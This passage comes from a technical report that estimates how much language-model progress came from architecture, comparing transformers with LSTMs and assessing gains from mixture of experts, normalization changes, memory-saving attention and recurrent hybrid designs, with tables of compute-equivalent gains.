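Progress at a fixed amount of compute is a better guide to what new ideas add. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach, the team's first author, estimates this progress at 1.58 times a year between 2012 and 2023 for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. The paper's first version gave 2.23 times a year for frontier models, and the revised total implies about 2.1. Even at 10^18 FLOP, the move to transformers accounts for almost all of the gain, according to Forethought.

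Gundlach checked the slower rate against the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a set loss as quickly as possible. The contest's records, combined with the cost of the original 2019 model, imply progress of about 1.61 times a year, which is close to the slower rate. The two sources differ more over 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover. The experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain for that period, while the contest implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some contest tricks don't carry over to larger models, but also that the experiments missed some real innovations.

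Because the transformer's gains depend on scale, a university group with a small budget would have gained much less from it than a leading company did. For the same reason, a design that will eventually matter a great deal may look only slightly better, or even worse, in a small test, so researchers can easily overlook it. Forethought adds that such designs become harder to miss as budgets grow. If the transformer had remained unknown until 2026, even a clumsy version would have beaten an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and someone would probably have noticed.

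### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Small networks are weak evidence about frontier models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the first version of the paper extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. That version fitted its curves only to points above 10^16 FLOP, and Epoch AI says the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. If so, the LSTM's exponent was estimated from about one order of magnitude of compute. Even the 29-fold gain at a loss of 4.4 would involve some extrapolation, since the fitted curve implies that the LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that loss.

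A small error in either slope can greatly change the result over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the 0.026 gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, or 0.0065, in each direction. This moved the total gain for 2023 from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold and as high as 35,860-fold.

The transformer's share is steadier. If the other improvements stay at 9.5-fold, those two totals give shares of 64% and 78%. Even if the slopes were equal, so that the LSTM's disadvantage never grew with scale, the share would still be about 44%. That figure combines the same 9.5-fold improvement with the efficiency gain at the small scale of the experiments, where an early transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM.

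It is harder to tell whether the team's LSTMs were as good as LSTMs can be. The transformer results can be checked against another study, which used the same tokenizer and similar data and found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, so they had no comparable check for the LSTM results. They point out that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that LSTMs might need similar effort. They can't rule out that other settings would shrink the gap or change its slope.

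Several of their choices could have held the LSTM back at larger scales. They kept it at one layer and made it wider, while the transformers became both deeper and wider. One layer beat two at the smallest and largest sizes they tested, but that is weak evidence about a network a thousand times larger. The LSTM also learned from shorter stretches of text, because its training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, a common shortcut for recurrent networks. The transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens.

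The short texts probably favoured the LSTM, though, because its fixed-size state never had to cover more than 128 tokens. It isn't clear which of these effects is stronger.

The exponents may also differ on other data. The DeepMind study behind the 2022 correction found an exponent of 0.154 for transformers with a different tokenizer and dataset. That is 0.061 higher than the value found here, a difference more than twice the gap between the LSTM and the transformer. Training both designs on the same data makes the comparison fair, but the gap may still differ on other text.

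### Earlier evidence on whether architecture changes the exponent

Some earlier research points the other way. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) found that better models lowered the error curve without changing its exponent in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal et al., 2022) similarly found that, in machine translation, a constant factor more data could generally make up for a worse architecture.

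But both studies measured how error falls with more data, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how it falls with more compute. A developer with more compute also builds a larger network, so the compute exponent depends on how well the architecture uses extra parameters. In the formula from the historical estimates, it equals αβ/(α + β), where α is the exponent for parameters and β the one for data. If both designs had a data exponent of 0.2, parameter exponents of 0.174 for the transformer and 0.101 for the LSTM would give compute exponents of 0.093 and 0.067. These parameter exponents are invented to fit, but they show that the findings can all be true if LSTMs mainly make poorer use of extra parameters.

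Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found evidence that the slopes differ. On speech, LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales. If the transformer is worse at small scales and better at large ones, its curve must be steeper somewhere in between. Gundlach and colleagues' curves have the same shape, although they cross well below the range used for the fits.

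*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also classes the transformer as an innovation whose benefits depend on compute. It estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain, using translation results from the original transformer paper. In one comparison, the transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and the best earlier model used 7.7 × 10^19, a ratio of 23. In the other, a larger transformer used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and performed about as well as a system that used 1.2 × 10^21, a ratio of 52.

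These ratios are consistent with a gain that was already large at 2017 compute budgets, but they give little evidence of how the gain changes with compute. The system in the 52-fold comparison was an ensemble of several convolutional networks, not LSTMs. Combining networks takes a lot of compute for a small improvement, so it inflates the ratio. Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models, but these tested changes within the transformer and didn't include LSTMs.

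The historical data might seem to contradict a change in exponents. Ho and colleagues tested a formula in which better exponents were the only form of software progress, and it predicted losses about as well as formulas with no software progress. The estimated terms for the change in exponents were only about 0.001 to 0.01, so the researchers judged the effect negligible.

But they tested for exponents that drift gradually with publication date, in every kind of model. Gundlach and colleagues propose a single jump in the exponent for models that switched families, with almost no change afterwards. A gradual trend fits such a jump badly. The jump is also small in absolute terms, at 0.026, and would be hard to detect among published models that differ in many other ways. The retraining experiments are therefore better evidence on this point, despite their small scale.

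### What parallel training adds

All these comparisons count arithmetic operations, so they leave out the time a transformer saves by processing all positions in a text at once, whereas an LSTM processes one token at a time. Developers can use more chips to train an LSTM by processing many texts in parallel, but beyond some point the extra texts add little to each update.

The transformer gets this speed by doing more arithmetic. It compares every token with every earlier one, so the work in attention grows with the square of the text's length. A FLOP count includes those extra operations but not the time saved. If an LSTM and a transformer reached the same loss with the same number of operations, the compute-equivalent gain would be 1, even if the LSTM took months longer.

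Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) show in *ParaRNN* how much time the sequential steps take. Their method, developed at Apple, guesses the network's internal state at every position in the text, then corrects all the guesses together using Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated approximation. Three corrections were enough for the networks they tested. Each correction combines positions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so a text of 512 tokens takes 9 rounds per correction, or 27 rounds in total instead of 512 steps.

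The method was up to 665 times as fast as simple step-by-step processing. It needs more arithmetic than the ordinary LSTM procedure, so it looks worse when measured in FLOPs, but a developer with thousands of chips and a deadline would still choose it for its speed.

The log shares credit all the growth in training compute to scaling, but developers couldn't have used much of that growth with the LSTMs of 2012, because the largest runs would have taken far too long. Nobody has measured how much of the growth depended on parallel training. Gundlach makes a related point about engineering work on transformers since 2019. That work seems to have cut the cost of a fixed training run only about twofold beyond the savings from cheaper hardware and fewer operations, but much of its value comes from making larger models possible.

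The transformer may not have been the only way to get this benefit. Danieli and colleagues used their method to train an LSTM variant with about 7 billion parameters. It reached a perplexity of 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer of similar size trained in the same way. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the LSTM so that it can train in parallel directly, and reports results that rival those of recent models, including transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, gives the best loss for a given amount of compute.

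These results suggest that recurrence itself does not cause the shallow slope. The 7-billion-parameter models took roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP to train, assuming the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The curves from Gundlach and colleagues imply that an old-style LSTM would need more than 2,000 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with that budget, whereas the new variant needed no more than the transformer.

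The new variant is very different from the old LSTM, though. Danieli and colleagues built it by replacing a transformer's attention with a simplified LSTM unit and adding parts from Mamba, another recent design. They kept the transformer's many layers and the feed-forward networks between them. Much of the old LSTM's disadvantage may therefore come from the rest of the network rather than the lack of attention. The 352-fold gain is best read as the advantage of an early transformer over the LSTMs available before it. It doesn't show what the field would have lost without attention, because researchers might have found another design that trained in parallel.

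### Why one estimate gives 20% and the other 72%

Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold gain out of a total of 22,000-fold, or 20% of software progress on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with 352-fold out of 3,360-fold, or 72%. Most of the difference comes from the size of the transformer's gain. Replacing 7.2 with 352 while keeping the total at 22,000 raises the share from 20% to 59%. The historical formula holds the transformer's gain constant at every scale, so it would tend to count any growth in the transformer's lead as general software progress.

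The rest of the difference comes from the choice of total. Gundlach and colleagues divide by the total for their own list of improvements, which leaves out better data. Using that total, 3,360, instead of the historical total of 22,000 raises the share from 59% to 72%. The 59% figure is a fairer estimate of the share of all software progress, provided that the historical total is about right and architecture had little to do with the unexplained part.

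It is still unclear how to credit gains that appeared only as compute grew. In the first version of the paper, the transformer's gain was about 91-fold at 2017 compute budgets and 725-fold at 2023 budgets. That eightfold increase required both the transformer and the larger budgets, but no further invention. The 72% figure counts all of it as architectural progress. An estimate of how much researchers achieved by inventing new designs after 2017 would exclude the increase.

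If the growing part is counted as architecture, the move to transformers accounts for about a quarter of the growth in effective compute since 2012, rather than the 8% implied by the 7.2-fold figure. On the first version's figures, a developer who kept using LSTMs would have needed about 91 times as much compute to keep up in 2017 and 725 times as much by 2023. The revised figure for 2023 is 352 times.

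## Gains from changes inside the transformer

A transformer built in 2026 still has the 2017 layout of attention, feed-forward networks and residual connections, but developers have replaced the original version of nearly every component. Most replacements that researchers have measured save little training compute. Mixture of experts is the main exception, though estimates of its gain range from about 2-fold to 20-fold.

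### Normalization, activation functions and position encoding

The numbers passing through a deep network can grow or shrink from layer to layer until training fails. Normalization limits this by rescaling each token's vector to a standard size. The 2017 transformer normalized after adding a layer's output to the residual path, so every layer rescaled the path. Modern models usually normalize only the copy of the vector that enters each layer, which makes deep networks more stable. Many also use RMSNorm, a simpler version that divides a vector by its typical size without first subtracting the mean.

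The activation function makes the feed-forward network non-linear. GeLU, an older choice, passes each number through a fixed curve. SwiGLU computes two projections of the same input, passes one through a curve and multiplies the result by the other, so one projection controls how much of the other gets through.

Attention also needs information about the order of the tokens. The 2017 design added a fixed pattern of sine waves to each token's vector. Rotary encoding instead rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that grows with position. How well two tokens match then depends on how far apart they are, not on where they are in the text.

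Gundlach and colleagues measured these changes in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They switched one component at a time, retuned the learning rate and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Rotary instead of sine-wave position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
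| RMSNorm instead of the older layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

The learning-rate schedule is part of the training recipe, but its effect is too small to matter here. The figure for rotary encoding is less certain than it looks, because Sanderson and colleagues estimated 1.7 while an earlier test found 1.1 to 1.3. The gain probably depends on text length, and these networks processed only 128 tokens at a time.

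### Why the gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues then reverted four components at once: normalization, activation function, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the older design would need 3.55 times the compute. It needed only 1.33 times as much, less than moving the normalization alone required.

They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T did because the rest of the car was designed for a different engine. Similarly, putting one old component into a modern transformer makes it worse partly because the component doesn't match the others. Putting all the old components back removes much of the mismatch.

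Overlap between improvements can also stop gains from multiplying. Suppose unstable training wastes half the compute and either of two changes fixes it. Adding each change separately to the old model would show a 2-fold gain for each, but the two together also give only a 2-fold gain. Removing just one of them from the new model would show no loss. Tests that add parts to an old model therefore tend to overcount improvements that overlap. Gundlach and colleagues instead removed parts from a new model, which tends to overcount improvements that depend on each other.

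The measured shortfall also depends heavily on the method. Curves fitted to many networks of different sizes give a combined gain of 1.33, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7. The second figure is probably the fairer one to compare with the predicted 3.55, because the separate gains also came from individual runs. It is about a quarter below the prediction. With either method, multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers will probably overstate their total effect.

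These small multipliers don't capture all the benefits of the changes. RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules also make training more stable and reliable, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Preventing a failed training run can be worth far more than a 9% saving, but comparisons of successful runs don't measure this benefit.

### Most proposed changes fail in a shared test

The components in the table are the ones that stayed in use, out of a much larger number of proposals. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many of the others in one shared setting. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that helped were either minor changes or had been developed in the codebase the study used. The team suspected that improvements often depend on implementation details.

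Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent followed up on that study in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They report that the earlier study tested more than 40 changes in a model of about 220 million parameters, and that about five were meaningful improvements. They tested 19 newer changes and combinations in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Their baseline already had RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary encoding. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens, with the same settings and almost exactly the same compute.

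Zhao and colleagues scored the models on the average of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to see how much the score varies by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Judged against that variation, six changes seemed to help, seven made no clear difference and six did harm. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 62%. Only two improvements remained after a correction for this:

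- Softpick, which sets the weakest attention weights to exactly zero, added 0.9 points.
- HybridNorm, which normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward network, added 0.7 points.

Training a 3-billion-parameter model with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts. The other results at that size look better than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 points in the smaller model. But the team trained the larger baseline only once, so if its score was low by chance, all seven changes could look better than they are. The ranking also changed between the two sizes, with Softpick falling from first place in the smaller model to sixth in the larger one.

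Some of the failed changes barely raised the loss. Replacing the usual weighting in attention with a sigmoid function increased it by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from loss would have badly understated the damage.

The study's main weakness is that Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change. They wanted to avoid giving some changes more attention than others, and they point to a case where tuning hardly helped, in which Narang and colleagues tried 25 sets of settings for one unsuccessful design and 23 still fell short. Even so, a change that needs a different learning rate would look worse in this study than it is. The results are good evidence that few changes work as drop-in replacements, but weaker evidence that the rest have no benefit.

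### How mixture of experts saves compute

In a dense transformer, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network in each layer. Mixture of experts replaces that network with many separate ones, called experts, and a small router. The router scores each expert using the token's vector and picks the few with the highest scores. Only those experts process the token, and the layer combines their outputs. Many designs also have a shared expert that processes every token. Developers usually add a penalty during training to spread tokens across the experts, because a router that keeps choosing the same few would leave the others mostly unused.

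Mixture-of-experts saves compute because a large network can store more of what it learned, but processing any one token requires only a little of it. Training compute depends on the active parameters, the ones each token uses. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters without changing the active number.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of the effect by comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one. The mixture-of-experts model has 384 experts in a layer, and each token uses 12 of them plus a shared one. It has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token. The dense model has 6.1 billion, all active. Both trained on a trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP for the mixture-of-experts model and 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense one, or about 7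 times as much.

The mixture-of-experts and dense models finished within about 0.01 of each other in loss, and the mixture-of-experts model averaged slightly higher on a wide set of tests, 45.5 against 44.0. But it scored lower on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, with 35.7 against the dense model's 48.0.

### Why estimates of the gain range from 2 to 20

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from mixture of experts is at most 2x, while Tian and colleagues predict more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP. Forethought interprets a third paper, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* by Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), as showing a 20x gain at only 10^20 FLOP.

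Much of the gap between 2 and 7 comes from differences in design and scale. Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and found that the gain depends on three things: training compute C, the share A of experts that each token uses, and the granularity G, which is higher when the experts are smaller and more numerous. Their fitted formula is:

gain = (A + 0.016)^(1.23 − 0.0761·log₁₀C + 0.0167·(log₂G)² − 0.117·log₂G)

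The paper doesn't specify the bases of its logarithms, but these bases reproduce its prediction of just over 7 and its best granularity of about 12. The number in brackets is below 1 for any sparse design, so the gain rises as the exponent becomes more negative. The table applies the formula to two designs. In one, each token uses a quarter of a set of fairly large experts, much like Mixtral, a well-known 2023 model that uses 2 of 8. The other is close to Tian and colleagues' test model.

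| Training compute | 25% of experts active, G = 2 | 3.1% of experts active, G = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 | 7.2 |

The formula therefore predicts a gain of about 2 for the less sparse design and 7 for a very sparse one with a large budget. In both cases the gain grows with compute, so mixture of experts is a scale-dependent improvement. The experiments behind the formula stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The comparison with the dense model is the only check at larger budgets, but it agrees with the prediction.

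An earlier study by Clark and colleagues (2022) found the opposite: the advantage faded in larger models. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the study's use of a fixed amount of training text. For a given compute budget, mixture-of-experts models do best with fewer active parameters and more text than dense models, so a fixed dataset leaves them undertrained.

The 20-fold figure is harder to explain. Krajewski and colleagues introduced granularity as something for developers to adjust, and found that making each expert as large as an ordinary feed-forward network is almost never the best choice. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives their formula for the loss:

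L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

N is the model's size, D is the number of training tokens, G is the granularity, and the other letters are fitted constants. Raising G shrinks the part of the loss that comes from limited model size, with diminishing returns because the constant a remains. The formula has no point at which experts become too small, but Tian and colleagues found one, and it came sooner when the router distributed tokens unevenly.

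Tian and colleagues suggest three reasons why their gains are lower than those of Krajewski and colleagues, who defined granularity differently, used a sparser base design with 1 in 64 experts active instead of 1 in 32, and kept the same training settings in all their experiments. The different definition mainly changes how designs are labeled. The extra sparsity also seems to explain too little, since using 1 in 64 experts raises the formula's prediction at 10^20 FLOP only from 4.6 to about 5.5. The training settings are therefore the most likely of the three reasons. Tian and colleagues found that the best settings change with the budget and differ between dense and sparse models, so fixed settings could easily distort the ratio.

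The 7-fold estimate has better support, because Tian and colleagues tuned both kinds of model and then tested the prediction. Using it instead of the 2-fold estimate in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting would raise their total gain from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold. On a log scale, mixture of experts would then supply 21% of software progress instead of 9%, and the share from the move from LSTMs to transformers would fall from 72% to 63%. But their accounting stops in 2023, and very sparse designs with small experts became common only later, so most of the extra gain came after the period they cover.

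These figures count only arithmetic. The hardware still has to hold every expert in memory, including those a token doesn't use, and send each token to its experts. The saving in time and money is therefore usually smaller than the saving in FLOP.

### Attention that stores less

Other changes inside the transformer reduce memory use but barely change the amount of arithmetic. For each token, attention computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier value to mix in. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. While a model generates text, it keeps all the earlier keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

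This store can become very large. Take a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value, at two bytes per number. It needs about half a megabyte for every token, or 52 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Several designs reduce this:

- Multi-query attention, from 2019, has all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. The store in the example shrinks to 1.6 gigabytes.
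- Grouped-query attention has small groups of heads share. With the common choice of 8 sets for 32 heads, the store is 13 gigabytes.
- Latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, stores one compressed vector per token and derives the keys and values from it.
- Sparse attention lets each token look at only some of the earlier ones. In a sliding window, these are the most recent ones.

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, limits attention to a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers and uses full attention in the fourth. For a text of 65,536 tokens, this cuts the key-value cache to about 30% of the size it would be with full attention in every layer.

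Some of these changes seem to bring no gain, or even a loss, when measured by training compute. A model that predicts slightly worse after the same training has a compute-equivalent gain below 1. Multi-query attention performed worse than the original design on texts of the same length, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and grouped-query and latent attention later recovered most of the loss.

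Developers use these designs anyway because memory limits how long a text the model can handle and how many users one chip can serve. Byrnes adds that, with the original form of attention, the memory demands of long texts would leave the chips almost idle. Neither a FLOP count nor loss on short passages measures these benefits, since short passages don't test whether a model can read a whole book. A FLOP count also omits the time saved by parallel training and by FlashAttention, which performs the same calculation with less movement of data. FlashAttention made some training setups about three times as fast without reducing the number of operations.

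Memory savings can also do harm that standard measures don't detect. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models with about 7 billion parameters on the same data, then used the same method to extend each one to handle long texts. The models differed in the length of text they first trained on and in whether they used grouped-query attention, sliding windows or QK norm, which normalizes queries and keys. Scores on a set of long-text tasks ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, and the loss during initial training explained only 29% of the variation.

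The harms were much worse in combination. A sliding window lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. More training on long texts did not close the gap. After 50 billion tokens, the worst design still scored lower than the design of Meta's Llama 3 had after 1 billion.

The measured effect of QK norm depends heavily on the test. It was among the six changes that seemed to help in Zhao and colleagues' study, which used texts of 1,024 tokens, but it was one of the most harmful choices on long texts. A figure for its gain would be misleading without the text length.

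### Canon layers and new residual connections

Recent experiments suggest that useful changes remain to be found, and that small tests can miss them. For example, attention is an elaborate way to pass a token information about the previous word, so Canon layers supply that information directly. They add to each token's vector a learned weighted sum of that vector and the vectors of the three tokens before it. Primer, an earlier transformer variant, used similar short-range mixing, but Canon layers place it at more points in the network.

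In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained transformers of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, with and without Canon layers. He trained each version at the two best learning rates from a wider search. In every setting, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. The layers add less than 0.2% to the parameter count and about 2% to 3% to the time per training step.

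At 8 billion parameters, the version with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 28% fewer training tokens. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. The savings in the other settings were between 25% and 37%, and they did not clearly shrink in larger models. These figures are approximate because MMLU scores move by 2 or 3 points from one checkpoint to the next. The Canon models also used rotary encoding on only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the gain can't be attributed to the Canon layers alone.

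An earlier experiment with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens had mostly failed to show the benefit, because the benefit was smaller than the variation between random seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained models of about the same size on less than a quarter as many tokens, which may partly explain why they found no clear difference from seven changes. But Allen-Zhu's later runs also used better data, so it isn't clear whether more tokens or better tokens made the benefit visible.

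Residual connections are the other active area. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, so later layers receive the earlier layers' outputs with equal weight. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari et al., 2026) describes the alternatives as different ways of storing and retrieving information across layers. Hyper-connections keep several running sums and learn how to mix them. A constrained version limits the mixing so that signals stay stable in deep networks. With attention residuals, each layer sets its own weights for the outputs of all earlier layers, much as attention weights earlier tokens.

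The evidence on these designs conflicts. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, hyper-connections lowered the average score by 2 points and failed to train at 3 billion parameters, while attention residuals lowered it by 6 points. The developers of both designs report benefits in much larger models. Zhao and colleagues also tested a simplified form of hyper-connections because their shared code couldn't support the full version, so their result is weak evidence about the full version.

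González-Martínez and colleagues propose another design, which keeps the ordinary running sum and adds a separate fixed-size memory that every layer can read and update. At 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, it had lower perplexity than tuned versions of the standard transformer, constrained hyper-connections and attention residuals. Tuning the alternatives makes the comparison fairer, but lower perplexity at two sizes doesn't show how much compute the design would save at the frontier.

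### Under tenfold since 2018?

Byrnes estimates a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, by multiplying three rough guesses. The first is a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, which raises Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2 to allow for refinements in DeepSeek-V3. The second is less than 1.5 for SwiGLU, RMSNorm, rotary encoding, the learning-rate schedule and better tokenizers combined. The third is 2 for everything Gundlach and colleagues left out, including changes since mid-2023. These multiply to at most 9, or about 30% a year. The estimate includes optimizers and tokenizers, so the architectural part should be smaller.

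Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, first put the total at 3 to 5 and raised it after readers objected. As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that can train a model to match GPT-2 for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. That 600-fold saving could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 8-fold better data, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 5-fold better learning algorithms. But Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total, so the check shows only that the estimate is possible.

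Mixture of experts is the strongest reason to raise the estimate. If its gain is 7 instead of 3, the product of the gains rises from 9 to 21. Canon layers would multiply that by another 1.4 for developers who use them, although the combined gain would probably be smaller than the full product.

The smaller components may also be worth more in large models. Gundlach and colleagues assume the gain from these components is constant, but if the small difference between the exponents of modern and 2017-style transformers is real, the gain would roughly double between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. Training a fully tuned 2018 transformer and a current one at several budgets up to 10^22 FLOP would test this. Scoring both on long texts as well would give a first estimate of the gain from memory-saving forms of attention, which the tenfold estimate leaves out.

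## The transformer's long dominance and the performance of its rivals

Nine years after its introduction, the transformer is still the basis of nearly every leading language model whose design is public. But its rivals have improved, and since 2025 several large developers have replaced most of the attention layers in their models with a newer kind of recurrent layer. In matched tests, these mixed models perform as well as standard transformers with roughly half to two-thirds as much training compute. No large developer is known to have dropped attention completely.

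### How alike current models are

Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds GPT-2 and the leading open models of 2025 surprisingly similar in structure, and asks whether the field is just refining the same basic design. Türkoğlu's *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines this question using a public code library maintained by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The library has reference code for most of those models. For each language-model architecture in it, Türkoğlu checked whether at least two of three core blocks (attention, the feed-forward network and the decoder layer that joins them) came from another model.

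| Year added | Architectures | With at least two borrowed blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| 2024 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| 2025 | 48 | 39 (81%) |
| 2026, to 13 November | 43 | 38 (88%) |

Llama, Meta's family of open models, supplied 80 of the 288 borrowed blocks. DeepSeek-V3 came next with 13.

Türkoğlu warns that part of this rise comes from how the library writes code. Around 2024, its maintainers began to write new models as edits of older ones, so borrowing a block became the normal way to add a model. The data can't distinguish the effect of this practice from a real convergence of designs. Still, some designs do differ very little. The library's attention code for Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, which introduce QK norm, plus a sliding-window option that is off by default. Even changes this small can matter a lot in training, and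 the code doesn't show whether these do.

Developers' own reports also rarely show whether a new component helped. In a random sample of 40 release reports, Türkoğlu found 73 claims of a new architectural or training idea. Only 19 came with a controlled test, meaning a comparison with and without the idea at the same model size, data and number of tokens. Another 20 came with a comparison that changed other things too, and 34 had none. Language models classified the claims, and although a script confirmed the quotations, no human has checked the classifications, so the exact counts could change. Still, if most claims lack a controlled test, a component's presence in a successful model is weak evidence that it helped.

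Beam, an open model released in November 2026, has a conservative design. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. Of its 52 layers, 49 are mixture-of-experts layers that activate 8 of 256 experts. Five of every six layers limit attention to the last 512 tokens, and the sixth covers the whole text. Beam also uses the familiar grouped-query attention, QK norm, rotary encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Reflection's own changes mostly keep training stable. One rescales the residual path at each step so that the signal doesn't grow with depth.

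Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, departs further from the standard design. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and routes each token to 16 of its 896 experts. Raschka, in *Blog and Notes*, counts 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, which is a recurrent design despite its name, and 24 layers of ordinary attention in compressed form. About three quarters of the layers therefore belong to a different architecture family, as this report uses the term.

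Kimi (2026) reports an improvement of about 2.5-fold in "scaling efficiency" over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That figure covers architecture, training recipe and data together. Even if architecture accounted for all of it, the gain would be well below the 7.2-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer, which is itself the low estimate.

Outsiders can't tell whether the leading closed models are hybrids too, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the models' layer layouts or sizes. The public evidence is mostly remarks by company leaders, such as Amodei's 2025 description of architectural improvements as tweaks to the basic transformer. Pachocki's assurance about the depth of OpenAI's models seems to rule out an old-style recurrent network, whose chain of hidden steps grows with every token. It probably doesn't rule out a design like Kimi K3's, since *Olmo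 Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such hybrids can run in parallel about as well as transformers can. Companies may disclose even less in future, since Amodei recently called for protecting "algorithmic secrets" (discussed by Raschka).

### A memory that never grows

Most of the transformer's rivals replace attention's growing store of keys and values with a matrix of fixed size. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives one of the simplest versions, called Lightning Attention:

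S_t = γ·S_(t−1) + v_t·k_tᵀ

Here S is the matrix, k_t and v_t are the key and value of the current token, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old entries fade. To read from the memory, the network multiplies S by the current token's query. If the query matches a stored key, the result is close to the value stored with it. The matrix works like a lookup table whose entries all share the same space.

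That sharing sets a limit. Two entries stay fully separate only if their keys are perpendicular, and with keys of 128 numbers at most 128 can be perpendicular to one another. After that, new entries blur old ones. The main designs try to use the limited space well:

- Mamba-2 computes the fading factor afresh for each token, so the network can keep some passages longer than others. Mamba belongs to the state-space models, which grew out of equations that engineers use for systems with a hidden internal state.
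- The xLSTM puts LSTM-style gates on a matrix memory, to control what it keeps and what it writes. RWKV is another recurrent network with learned fading.
- Gated DeltaNet first reads what the matrix already returns for the new key and writes only the correction. If the stored value is 3 and the new one is 5, plain addition would leave 8, while a full correction adds 2 and leaves 5.
- Kimi Delta Attention adds a separate fading factor for each dimension of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as a finer-grained Gated DeltaNet.

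Except in some versions of xLSTM and RWKV, all these updates make the new matrix a linear function of the old one. Hardware can therefore combine the updates for many tokens at once, which removes the old LSTM's biggest disadvantage in training.

They are often called "linear attention" because their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. This saves little on short texts. In a dense transformer with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, comparing tokens with one another adds about 15% to the rest of the arithmetic at 8,000 tokens. At 65,000 tokens it more than doubles the total. This seems to match results in practice, since *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier studies in which linear attention became faster than full attention from about 8,000 tokens. If developers do most of their pretraining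 on texts of 8,000 tokens or fewer, a large saving in training compute must come from learning more per token.

### Matched tests with 7 and 8 billion parameters

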